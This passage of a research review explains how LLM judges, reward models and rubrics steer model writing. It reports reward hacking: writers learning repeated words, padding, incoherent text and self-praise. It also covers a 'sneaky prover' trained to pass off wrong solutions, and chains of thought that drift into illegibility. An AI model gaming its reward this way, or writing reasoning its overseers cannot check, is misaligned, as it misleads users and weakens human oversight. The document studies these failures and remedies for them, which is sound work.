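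Saakyan and colleagues then tested whether language models could find the same expressions that the writers had marked. Frontier models did much better than chance but had particular trouble with expressions that fail in context. A simple scoring rule shows how this weakness could reward bad writing. Suppose that a judge adds one point for each striking phrase and takes off two for each one it recognises as out of place. Let w be the chance that a new phrase is out of place and d the share of such phrases that the judge recognises. Adding a phrase then changes the score on average by

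1 − 2dw

For a reader who notices every misplaced phrase, d is 1, and adding phrases lowers the score when more than half of them are out of place. For a judge that detects one misplaced phrase in five, the change in score is 1 − 0.4w, which is positive even when every new phrase is out of place. Under this rule, any judge that detects fewer than half of the misplaced phrases will always reward adding another phrase. The point values are invented, but the problem arises whenever a judge credits striking language more reliably than it penalises language that doesn't fit.

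Ordinary validation could easily miss this weakness. The writers marked an expression as failing in context in only about 8% of their ratings, so a judge that never flagged one would still agree with them about 92% of the time. To find it, a developer has to measure separately what share of the bad phrases the judge catches.

### Predictable writing and longer writing

Wataoka and colleagues reported the opposite preference in 2024, finding that LLM judges give higher scores than people do to text that is easy for the judge to predict. Heilig's extreme sentences are presumably very hard to predict, so a single preference probably doesn't explain both results. The results come from different judges, questions and kinds of text, and a judge might favour familiar prose among ordinary stories but still overrate a sentence full of grand vocabulary.

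Nik Khah and Bahreini's study mainly tested whether training teaches judges to prefer predictable writing. Training does make models write more predictably. Stories by the trained OLMo-2 models were 7–9% less surprising per token than stories by their base model, and Zephyr's were 24–25% less surprising than its base model's, as measured by a base model from the other family. Each judge then compared 200 pairs of intact stories written by models from the other family.

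Training hardly changed the models as judges. When they chose the better of two stories, no trained model's estimated preference for the more predictable one was even one percentage point higher than its base model's. The estimates are imprecise because the study used only ten writing prompts, but the researchers put an upper limit of about 5 points on the increase, even for pairs that differed widely in predictability. Each pair also combined stories from different stages of training, so the study can't separate a preference for predictability from a preference for the later models' writing.

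They tried to remove this confusion by having one Zephyr model write stories that differed only in predictability, but failed. Asking for an improbable story didn't make the result less predictable. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, made the stories less predictable but also damaged them. In one story, a river appears on a map, but in the next line it hasn't existed for centuries, and a paragraph later it must have been erased.

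The two researchers scored eight pairs of stories without knowing how each story had been produced. They preferred the more predictable story in six pairs. A judge that made the same choices might simply be penalising incoherence, which is what a developer would want. Eight pairs are too few to show how often that happens, and the researchers had chosen some of them for being extreme.

Length had a clearer effect. The table shows how much a judge's probability of choosing a story changes when the story is twice as long as its rival and equally predictable. The figures are calculated from the study's estimates, assuming that it used natural logarithms of length.

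| Judge | "More creative" | "Better" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | +0.3 points | −4.8 points |
| OLMo-2 final | +7.5 points | −11.0 points |
| Zephyr base | +8.4 points | +4.9 points |
| Zephyr after DPO | +14.0 points | +12.1 points |

Training strengthened the preference for longer stories when the judges were asked about creativity. When they were asked which story was better, it strengthened Zephyr's preference for longer stories and OLMo-2's preference for shorter ones. A standard length penalty would therefore reduce Zephyr's bias but worsen OLMo-2's. The generation program also cut stories off at 220 tokens, so some of the longest end mid-sentence, and OLMo-2's lower ratings for those may be justified.

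These figures come from two families of small models, and larger judges may behave differently. Still, they are a reason to measure how length affects a judge's assessments, using the question it will actually be asked, before correcting for length. One way is to pair each text with a copy padded with words that add no information.

### Comparison with human readers

Henry Shevlin, associate director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, was not involved in Heilig's research. He told AFP that the effect was a way for an AI's "rational judgment" to be "short circuited", but he wasn't sure that people were very different. He argued that almost all forms of reasoning have blind spots and biases.

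Haverals and Martin (2026) give this argument some support in *The Human-Authorship Halo*. They had GPT-4 write its own versions of 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. Then 556 people and 13 AI models chose which of two passages better matched a given style. Some saw no author labels, some saw the correct labels, and some saw the labels reversed.

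| Share choosing GPT-4's passage | No labels | Correct labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| AI models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

The labels changed people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' by 34.3, although the passages were the same. The same bias was thus about two and a half times as strong in the models. A developer can avoid this bias by removing any mention of the author from the judge's prompt. The experiment didn't test nonsense, however, so it doesn't show whether people would also admire Heilig's sentences.

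Even if individual readers were just as easily fooled, optimising against an LLM judge would be riskier, because a developer can query the same model a million times, and a phrase that gets an undeserved high score once will probably get one again. A panel of readers is harder to fool as long as its members make different mistakes, although the label experiment shows that people share some biases too. Shevlin was concerned about processes with little human oversight. He said the effect could leave academic journals that use language models to review submissions, for example, "ripe for exploitation".

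There is also evidence that LLM judges agree with expert readers about some aspects of writing. Saakyan and colleagues tested their best-performing judge on a separate set of texts for which experts' preferences were known. Its novelty ratings matched those preferences well, and better than an n-gram metric did. However, Nik Khah and Bahreini cite a 2024 study by Chakrabarty and colleagues in which LLM judges agreed poorly with professional writers about creative writing.

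Newer models may account for part of the difference, but the task also matters. A judge can be good at finding phrases experts admire and still be poor at finding the ones they would cut. That may be good enough for a developer who uses the judge to choose between competent drafts, but it is much riskier when a writer can keep adding striking phrases until the score stops rising.

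## Training writers on learned reward models and rubrics

A judge that overrates showy phrases does the most damage when its scores are used to train the writing model, because training can make a rare phrase common. A program can't check a story the way it checks a sum, so developers who train models to write fiction or long answers usually score the outputs with either a reward model trained on people's choices or an LLM judge given a rubric.

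### The Bradley–Terry model

Reward models use the Bradley–Terry model to turn the difference between two texts' scores into a probability that the higher-scoring one is preferred. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952 to rank items from paired comparisons. A one-point lead means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead means an 88% chance.

Let r(x, y) be the score of text y for prompt x, and let P be the probability that the model gives to the choice people actually made, text y⁺ over text y⁻. Training adjusts the network to minimise the average, over all recorded pairs, of

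loss = −log P = log(1 + e^−(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)))

The size of each correction is proportional to 1 − P, so a pair that the network already orders correctly and confidently changes it little. The loss doesn't constrain the scores of texts unlike those in the pairs, so these scores depend on whatever features the network happened to learn.

Training a reward model for fiction requires many pairs of stories in which one is preferred. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) took these pairs from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to a prompt and other users vote on them. They kept stories with at least 10 upvotes and paired those whose votes differed clearly. The higher-voted story also had to be the later post, so that it couldn't have won just by being visible for longer. The longer story won in 65% of the resulting pairs, so they removed pairs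 until longer and shorter stories won equally often. That left 43,827 pairs for training.

The best reward model, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, agreed with the votes on 78% of separate test pairs, compared with 73% for the best LLM judge tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o also wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and crowd workers tended to prefer the story the reward model scored highest to the one it scored lowest. This is an easy test, since the two stories are as far apart in score as possible, but it suggests the model is useful for selecting among ordinary drafts.

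Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs closely and found that the losing stories were more often dry or confusing than ungrammatical or incoherent. Stories with 10 upvotes are rarely gibberish, so the reward model was trained on few examples that could teach it to penalise gibberish. They also excluded stories longer than 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, so balancing the lengths removed a bias only within that range.

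### Group-relative training

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) suits a Bradley–Terry score well because both depend only on differences between scores. The advantage Aᵢ of text i is its score minus the average for its group, divided in some versions by the group's standard deviation. Without that division, four stories that score 11.0, 11.4, 11.4 and 12.2 have a mean of 11.5 and advantages of −0.5, −0.1, −0.1 and +0.7. Training makes every word of the last story more likely in that context and every word of the others less likely.

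Two terms limit how far this goes. For each token, let ρ be its probability under the model being trained, divided by its probability under the version that wrote the sample. In the form given by Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, training maximises the average of

min(ρAᵢ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ) − β × KL

where clip keeps ρ between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, a token in a good story earns nothing more once its probability has risen by a fifth in that update. KL is the divergence from the starting model, and β sets the penalty for it. Each update is small, but hundreds of them can still move the model a long way.

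A little algebra shows how a habit spreads. Suppose that some feature adds b points to a story's score and appears in a share p of the stories. Stories with the feature then gain b(1 − p) in advantage, and stories without it lose bp. The average push towards the feature is proportional to

b × p(1 − p)

This is greatest when p is 50% and tiny when p is 1% or 99%. A rewarded habit therefore spreads slowly at first, then quickly, until nearly every story has it. After that, comparing stories within each group gives almost no information for or against the habit, because almost no stories lack it.

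### Two hundred steps on a story reward model

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a writer on the LitBench reward model. They started from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which could already follow instructions, and ran 200 training steps. In each step the model wrote 16 stories for each of 32 prompts, or about 100,000 stories in all.

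The results were checked on a public benchmark, EQ-Bench Creative Writing v3. The writer produces 96 stories, and an LLM judge scores each one on 22 criteria, some of which are faults. The overall score runs from 0 to 100.

The reward model's score rose throughout training, but the benchmark score peaked at 58.9 and fell to 54.8 by the last step. Because the peak is the highest of several noisy measurements, some drop would be expected even without a real decline, but the average over the last 50 steps was also well below the peak, at 56.0.

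By the end of training, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The researchers measured this on 971 prompts that the model had not trained on. The model's private reasoning also changed, although the reward model never scored it. The share that named r/WritingPrompts, the source of the prompts, rose from 1% to 59%.

One story with "galactic" in it may be perfectly good. The repetition only becomes apparent across several stories, so a reward model that scores one story at a time can't detect it, and a study in which each reader rates a single story would not reveal it either. Baldo and colleagues saw the same problem in a second task, where they trained a model to reply to people in counselling conversations, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%.

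Other faults damaged individual stories. The researchers had a second model look for flaws in high-scoring stories during a companion run, which added penalties for whatever it found. The earliest findings came at steps 10 and 15, when the reward was still almost entirely the reward model's score:

- Dialogue that sounded deep but contradicted itself. In one story a character says "I want to die" and is told "You are dead".
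- Garbled fragments, such as stray Chinese characters in the middle of an English phrase.

The first is a failure of coherence and the second of readability. Later findings included a cereal mascot called Toby who became "the Tiger" partway through, villains who abandoned their beliefs after one short speech, and a sheep whose existence prevented the destruction of continents. Many stories were well over 2,000 words long and had several epilogues. The reward model's training data was balanced for length but contained nothing that long, so the balancing did not prevent this.

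### Penalties written during training

Baldo and colleagues call their remedy Dynalize. Every five steps, a large model (GLM 5.2) receives 32 recent samples with their scores, marked as above or below their group's average. Its instructions are to find flaws that the higher-scoring samples share and to describe each one precisely enough that a judge could spot it in a single text. The program keeps a proposed penalty only if the flaw occurs for at least two prompts and no existing penalty covers it. A smaller model then checks every new sample against the current list, and the reward becomes

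r(x, y) = r_RM(x, y) − λ Σⱼ hⱼ(x, y)

where r_RM is the reward model's score and hⱼ is 1 if the text has fault j and 0 otherwise. The researchers set λ to 0.5. A story that scores 12 but has three of the listed faults ends up with 10.5, less than a clean story that scores 11. The program drops a penalty when no sample triggers it any longer.

The size of λ limits what the penalty can do. If a fault adds b points to the reward model's score, and the judge detects it in a share d of the stories that have it, including the fault still raises the average reward whenever b > λd. With λ = 0.5 and a perfect judge, this holds for any fault that adds more than half a point, which is a modest lead, equivalent to a 62% chance of being preferred.

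| Story writing | Peak benchmark mark | Average, steps 150–200 | Last step | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| With Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

The penalised writer's mark peaked higher and kept most of its gain, although it also fell slightly by the end. The last column shows how misleading the reward had become. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the unpenalised writer's lead of 1.26 points predicts that readers will prefer its story about 78% of the time.

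That prediction remains untested, because the benchmark relies on an LLM judge and no people compared the stories. The judge was GLM 5.2, which also wrote the penalties, so the model that scored the stories had also defined the faults that Dynalize trained the writer to avoid. In the counselling task, the researchers repeated the scoring with two other judges, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and Dynalize's advantage was at least as large. They report no such check for the stories.

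The decline without penalties is easier to believe, because GLM 5.2 was not used in that run until the grading. If GLM 5.2 overrates impressive-sounding nonsense, as Heilig found GPT models do, its scores may even understate the decline.

### Retraining the reward model

Baldo and colleagues used a list of exploited faults, with examples, to try to repair the reward model in the counselling task. From the training samples they built about 15,000 new pairs, each pairing a high-scoring reply that had none of the listed faults with a reply to the same message that had at least one. They added these to the original 30,000 or so pairs and trained a new reward model.

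When the writer was trained on the new reward model, the reward again rose while the benchmark score rose and then fell. Most of the faults found in this run were new. Many of the original faults had been forms of wordiness, whereas the new ones included one-word replies such as "Night." that ended a conversation without warmth. The extra pairs had probably taught the reward model to favour brevity, which the writer then took too far. Replies that piled up several questions appeared in both runs.

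The original reward model agreed with 78.48% of the test preferences and the new one with 78.61%. Despite their nearly identical accuracy, the two models rewarded different faults, and neither figure indicated that training would go wrong. The test pairs come from ordinary replies, while the damage happens in replies that a writer produces often only after being optimised against the reward model.

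The benchmark score still rose and then fell when training used longer conversations. The writer continued its own conversations with a simulated patient, so that the reward model would have the earlier turns as input and could give a repeated "Okay" a lower score.

### Comparing texts instead of scoring them

Jia and colleagues at Alibaba changed the form of the reward. They trained two versions of Qwen3-32B-Base, which had been trained only to predict text, to answer writing requests, mostly in Chinese. One version used GRPO with a conventional reward model that gives each text a single score. The other used a judge model, itself trained with RL, that reads two texts, writes principles for comparing them, critiques both, and scores each out of 10.

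To use the pairwise judge in training, the program picks one text from each group at random as a temporary reference. Texts that beat the reference get an advantage of +1, and the rest get −1. If the results for a prompt are too one-sided, the program discards the prompt, because the reference was probably unusually good or bad.

The table also includes a model trained on example answers without RL. Self-explanation means text added to tell the reader how well the answer meets the request.

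| Training | Mean length | Self-explanation | WritingBench (out of 10) | In-house test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL, single-score reward model | 1,872 | 417 | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| RL, pairwise judge | 1,292 | 58 | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Examples only | 1,251 | 125 | 8.56 | 3.31 |

More than a fifth of the average response from the model trained with the single-score reward model consisted of self-praise or self-justification. During training, some of its responses degenerated into largely unreadable gibberish. Although it was the worst of the three models, it had the best result on WritingBench, a public benchmark that uses LLM judges with rubrics, so a developer who relied on that benchmark would have released it.

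Surprisingly, the single-score model was more accurate than the pairwise judge, agreeing with people on 64.7% of test pairs of creative texts compared with 57.5%. Jia and colleagues had trained the pairwise judge on far less data and stopped early because training had become too slow.

The less accurate judge probably did better partly because a win counts as +1 however large it is. With single scores, a text that exploits a serious scoring error can get a reward far above the rest of its group, and training then pushes hard towards it. Requiring the judge to write a critique may also have helped. The experiment changed the judge and the advantage calculation together, so it can't separate these explanations.

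The in-house test is also a reward model, though Jia and colleagues report that its scores match people's judgements well. Their human evaluation compared a different pair of models, both of which started from the model trained on examples. Over 166 requests, people preferred the model trained with the pairwise judge 28 times and the one trained with single scores 18 times, and rated the rest equal. That difference could easily be due to chance. People more clearly preferred the pairwise-trained model to the starting model, choosing it 47 times and the starting model 13 times.

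### The funniest joke according to GPT-4.1

A developer with no recorded preferences can prompt a strong model for scores and train on those. The LessWrong forum post *Generating the funniest joke with RL according to GPT-4.1* (2025) describes a small, informal trial. Qwen3-8B wrote jokes, GPT-4.1 scored them, and Qwen was trained on the scores with GRPO.

When GPT-4.1 was asked only how funny each joke was, it gave well-known jokes good scores, and Qwen kept repeating them. A more detailed rubric that rewarded originality stopped this, but Qwen's typical joke became an absurdity with a "bonus joke" at the end. A bonus joke about a tiny alien spaceship helped one response earn 6 out of 10 for humour and 7 for originality.

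The next prompt asked for a single score for humour, with originality as one consideration. The winning joke starts with a cat and a laser pointer. The cat then speaks and gets fired, and the joke moves on to wizardry, a portal to a "Realm of Snacks", mice forming a union, and a message on LinkedIn. No prompt had asked for anything "absurd" or "oddly profound", so the post concludes that Qwen had learned what GPT-4.1 scores highly. Heilig suspects that the same thing happened to GPT-5's prose on a larger scale.

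Each sentence of the joke is easy to read, but the sentences don't form one line of thought. Judges could detect this. When a commenter asked Claude about the joke, it gave a score of 6 out of 10. When he added that he would be asking about many jokes, some of them bad, and wanted complete honesty, Claude lowered the score to 3 and described the joke as a collection of random thoughts. Another commenter tried something similar, and Claude called the joke disjointed but still gave it 7, so asking for a critique wouldn't have been enough to make the score reflect the incoherence.

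All the models are now old, and nobody measured how funny people found the jokes. A commenter suggested averaging the scores of three judges. This is a form of the ensembles discussed under best-of-n selection, and it helps only where the judges' errors differ.

### Rubrics made of yes-or-no criteria

Developers now often replace the overall score with a checklist written for each prompt. An LLM judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the program adds up the weights. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the general formula. With wₖ for the weight of criterion k, negative if it describes a fault, and gₖ = 1 if the judge says that it applies, the reward is

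R = [Σ wₖgₖ over desired features + Σ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ) over faults] / Σ |wₖ|

A hypothetical rubric for a question about fever might give 5 points for saying when to see a doctor and 3 for advising plenty of fluids. Being too wordy has a weight of −2, so an answer that avoids it earns 2 points. A rambling answer that includes both pieces of advice scores (5 + 3 + 0) / 10 = 0.8. A concise one that leaves out the fluids scores (5 + 0 + 2) / 10 = 0.7.

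A rubric with no criterion for wordiness doesn't penalize padding. If it lists only things to include, an extra sentence raises the expected score whenever it has any chance of meeting another criterion. Under ROUGE, by contrast, an extra word raises the expected F-score only if its chance of matching the reference exceeds half the current F-score.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). At intervals, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit and measured the share, by weight, that all three frontier models in a reference panel rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

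Both judges made similar kinds of mistakes. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or was merely on the right topic. A better judge made these mistakes about one-seventh as often.

But a better judge can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel compared the trained model's answers with those of the original model. Using the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model for 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the original for 78.4%. Their marks, on a scale from 1 to 7, changed as follows:

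| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

The answers had become 2.8 times as long. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and under 9% rewarded it for being correct or leaving something out. It is easier to list what a good answer should mention than all the ways it could be bloated or subtly wrong.

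The comparison without a rubric was not entirely neutral, because its prompt listed conciseness as a quality to judge and said that a long list with several errors should score below a short, accurate answer. Those instructions may explain some of the preference for the original model, but they are reasonable for judging medical advice, and the drop in conciseness is very large. The judges in this study were all models, and the panel did not rate readability or coherence.

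Under the strong judge, scores kept improving on HealthBench, an outside benchmark with physician-written rubrics, despite the problem. This is probably because about three quarters of HealthBench's rubric weight also rewards including content.

### Leaving out criteria at random

Training against a fixed rubric can eventually reduce an answer to its headings. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade answers to new questions. In the medical run with the 8-billion-parameter model, Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers kept rising to 72%.

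Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria such as "well-organized" but contained very little information. In the science run, every late answer reached the length limit. Such answers are easy to read word by word, but they have hardly any line of thought to follow.

The remedy is to score each prompt on a random subset of its criteria, drawn again at every training step:

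R = Σ mₖwₖsₖ / Σ mₖwₖ

Here sₖ is 1 if the answer meets criterion k, and mₖ is 1 if the program has kept that criterion for this step. All the answers to a prompt share the same subset of criteria so that their scores are comparable. The judge already grades the whole rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra calls.

On average, leaving out criteria doesn't change which answers get the higher rewards. It adds noise, mostly to answers whose advantage depends on a single heavily weighted criterion. An answer that is better in many small ways keeps most of its advantage whichever criteria remain. Yang and colleagues offer this as motivation and don't claim to have shown that it explains why the method works.

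| Criteria left out (8-billion-parameter model) | Medical: peak | Medical: steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

These are the stronger judge's scores, in per cent. The peaks hardly differ, so the method mainly slows the later decline without stopping it. By the end of the 600-step science run, the score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak with the whole rubric and 16.4 points with half of it. Stopping near step 200 would have been better than either. Leaving out 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than leaving out none.

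Rubrics often contain overlapping criteria, which weakens the method. If three criteria cover much the same thing and the program drops each independently with a probability of one half, it drops all three together only one time in eight. Grouping similar criteria and dropping them as a block raises that to one in two, and it improved the results further for both subjects.

In an ordinary training run, it is hard to tell which of a judge's biases a writer is exploiting. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) therefore plants known biases in a judge to identify when a writer begins to exploit them. A test bed like this could show whether randomly omitting rubric criteria helps against some biases more than others. Random omission can't help with qualities the rubric never mentions, because they won't be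 in any subset of its criteria.

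## Readability of reasoning text under correctness rewards

Reward models and rubrics damage writing when they reward something that readers don't want. A program that checks the final answer to a mathematics problem rarely has this problem, but it doesn't evaluate anything the model writes before the answer. Many language models now write thousands of words of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. When developers reward only the answer, as they often do, the reasoning can become hard to read even if every answer is scored correctly.

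### Drift without an error in the score

If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns nothing, a clear proof and a page of half-sentences get the same reward when they reach the same answer. The earlier formula for how a habit spreads, an average push of b × p(1 − p), still applies, but b is now the amount by which the habit raises the chance of a right answer. A habit that doesn't change that chance has b = 0, so on average training neither encourages nor discourages it.

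A habit of mixing Chinese words into English reasoning can still spread by chance. In a group of 16 outputs, for example, eight might be right and two of the 16 might contain a Chinese word in the middle of an English line. Group-relative training gives every word in a right output an advantage of +1 and every word in a wrong one −1. If the Chinese word has no effect on the answer, there is a 23% chance (8/16 × 7/15) that both outputs containing it are right, in which case training makes the habit more likely, and the same chance that both are wrong, in which case training makes it less likely. Over thousands of questions these effects mostly cancel out, so chance alone is a poor explanation for a large and steady change.

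Training is more likely to change a model's wording if the change improves accuracy, even slightly. If switching languages produces one more right answer in every hundred attempts, the benefit b is 0.01, and the reward doesn't penalize the switch for making the text harder to read. Wording can also change as a side effect of other training, because the same weights produce all of the model's text. For example, the story-writing model began naming a Reddit forum in its reasoning, which was not scored. A reward for correct answers does not restore the earlier wording, whatever caused the change.

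The correctness score is accurate, but it doesn't measure readability, much as the medical rubrics had no criterion for wordiness. The answers do improve, so this isn't metric exploitation. The remedies for a faulty judge, such as adding a second answer checker or using an ensemble, don't help because the additional checkers would give the same scores.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company's researchers trained it from a base model with RL alone, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. The tasks were in mathematics, programming and logic, and the reward gave equal weight to reaching a correct result and to putting the reasoning between two markers. The researchers avoided learned reward models for these tasks because they had seen models exploit them during large-scale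 training.

The correctness reward raised the model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition for American high-school students from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and some of the changes in wording were probably useful. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent as the model increasingly went back over its own work. One intermediate version wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here."

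But the researchers also found the reasoning hard to read, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought. They attributed the mixing to the base model's training on text in several languages.

GRPO penalizes a model for moving away from a reference model. In DeepSeek's training, this penalty could slow a change in style but couldn't limit how far the style eventually moved. The penalty had a weight of only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the current one every 400 steps, or about 25 times over the 10,400 steps of training.

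### The language-consistency reward

DeepSeek's next model, R1, first learned from thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. The researchers then added a reward for keeping to one language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

The total reward includes the fraction of words in the chain of thought that are English, added directly to the other terms. A chain of thought with 180 English words out of 200 therefore adds 0.9. If a right answer adds 1 point, writing a tenth of the words in Chinese instead of English increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 10 percentage points.

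The language reward measures only one cause of poor readability. "Monday the the airport on storm closed" would get the full reward, and so would a page of English jargon. After the first stage of RL, DeepSeek also collected about 600,000 reasoning samples with correct answers for further training, and filtered out chains of thought with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. R1's improved readability therefore can't be credited to the language reward alone.

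To test the language-consistency reward separately, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. The model trained without the reward kept to one language less and less as training went on. Adding the reward kept language consistency stable and left mathematics results about the same, but made programming results slightly worse. The researchers accepted this loss because people prefer the more readable text. They tested only one small model, so the result is weak evidence of how much improving readability lowers scores in general.

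The same project also had an ordinary case of metric exploitation. During training on a learned reward model for helpfulness, the reward model's score rose while performance on competitive programming problems fell. R1's final RL stage used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of its 1,700 steps. Better checks of the answers would have exposed the faulty reward model, whereas R1-Zero's problem was apparent only to someone reading the reasoning.

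### Solutions that people struggled to check

Six months before R1, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured how this kind of training affects human readers in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics problems, rewarding only correct final answers. The solutions first grew longer as the model began to solve each problem in several ways, then became largely unintelligible, though the model still produced correct answers.

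Human contractors then had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was valid. They could do this reliably for solutions written before the RL training, but were noticeably slower and less accurate on those written after it. The drop was largest on problems that the model couldn't solve reliably, where a human check is most needed.

Part of this effect may come from length, because a solution that works through the problem three times is harder to check within a 45-second limit, even if every sentence is clear. Kirchner and colleagues studied legibility, meaning how easily someone can check a solution, and readability is only one part of that.

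### Training against a small verifier

Their remedy was a game between a "prover", which writes solutions, and a much smaller "verifier", which estimates whether they are correct. In each round, the verifier first learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using the Bradley–Terry loss. The prover then trains to write solutions that the verifier will score highly, producing correct ones in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. These solutions are added to the verifier's training data for later rounds, so the verifier becomes harder to fool.

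The most effective reward used V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average for the same problem and role:

| Verifier's score | Answer fits the role | Answer doesn't fit the role |
|---|---|---|
| Above average (V′ > 0) | +V′ | −V′ |
| Average or below | −1 | −1 |

A helpful prover receives a reward of −1 for a correct but unconvincing solution, the same as for an unconvincing wrong one. It must therefore present its solutions clearly to get a positive reward. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but training went less well.

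After several rounds of training, the helpful prover solved substantially more problems than it had at the start, and contractors could check its solutions about as well as those it wrote before training. It still solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness, and the researchers call this gap a legibility tax.

The helpful prover's lower accuracy could have come from the training setup rather than from writing clearly, so it doesn't prove that unintelligible writing helped the other model to reason. One set of weights played both the helpful and the sneaky role, which may be why the helpful prover's accuracy dipped at the end of each round. The reward also ranked being convincing above being right, which could have lowered accuracy too.

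A clear solution can be wrong. In later rounds, the sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler and the contractors caught fewer of them, although this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

The method worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's training compute. With a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training was unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were illegible. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect this happened because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself, but they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

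The results at least suggest that legibility depends on the reader. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) makes this explicit, using "weak-to-strong legibility" for the goal that weaker models should be able to follow a stronger model's reasoning. Developers might want this so that a cheap model can monitor an expensive one or learn from it. The contractors' results suggest that text a small model can check is also easier for people to check, but the evidence comes from school mathematics and old models.

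Kirchner and colleagues suggest separating the chain of thought from the explanation that readers see, to avoid the loss of accuracy that comes from training for legibility. DeepSeek did something similar with R1, scoring helpfulness only on the final summary to interfere less with the reasoning. This protects readers who need only the explanation, but doesn't help those who have to read the chain of thought itself.

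### Illegible reasoning in newer models

R1's reasoning appears to have stayed readable after its release. In the LessWrong note *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist had R1 answer 100 difficult science questions three times each, and GPT-4o scored the reasoning for illegibility, with 7 or more counting as highly illegible. The average score was 2.28, and no chain of thought scored above 5. Because the judge was another language model, these scores are a rough guide to what people would find hard to read.

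At first, some requests in the run went to a second hosting company, whose responses often had no final answer, apparently because the model ran out of tokens while still reasoning. The author then repeated the test with a single company. A badly configured service can make a model's reasoning look worse than it is, so researchers need to check how well the hosted model performs before blaming its training.

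More recent evidence comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of a single model released in June 2026. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from the model's training and had earlier Claude models summarise them for researchers. The most notable finding was illegible reasoning during long attempts at a task in a few RL environments. The model began to use invented jargon, odd punctuation and emojis, but usually returned to more normal language shortly before using a tool or replying to a person.

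The worst case was a card puzzle. Near the end of training, in most episodes with long reasoning, the model began with understandable sentences that gradually became incomprehensible. In the published excerpt, hyphens replace the spaces between words, arrows link one move to another, and skull emojis seem to mark dead ends. The excerpt also includes a German curse and a long scream in capital letters. Anthropic describes it as extreme.

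The finished model has a milder form of the problem. Its reasoning text is somewhat denser than that of earlier models, with more jargon and a telegraphic style, and in rare cases a passage is almost completely illegible. Some people who tried the model before release also complained that its writing was dense and hard to follow, and that it volunteered fewer explanations of what it was doing. Drift that starts in the reasoning might therefore spread to the text users read, although these complaints don't show where the style came from.

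### Does the illegible text help the model?

There are three plausible and compatible explanations for the strange text. It might be a useful shorthand that lets the model keep track of more in less space. It might be a harmless by-product that the model has learned to ignore. Or training may have given the model no incentive to write clearly. This would explain why the text doesn't return to normal, but one of the other two explanations, or chance, would still have to account for how the change began.

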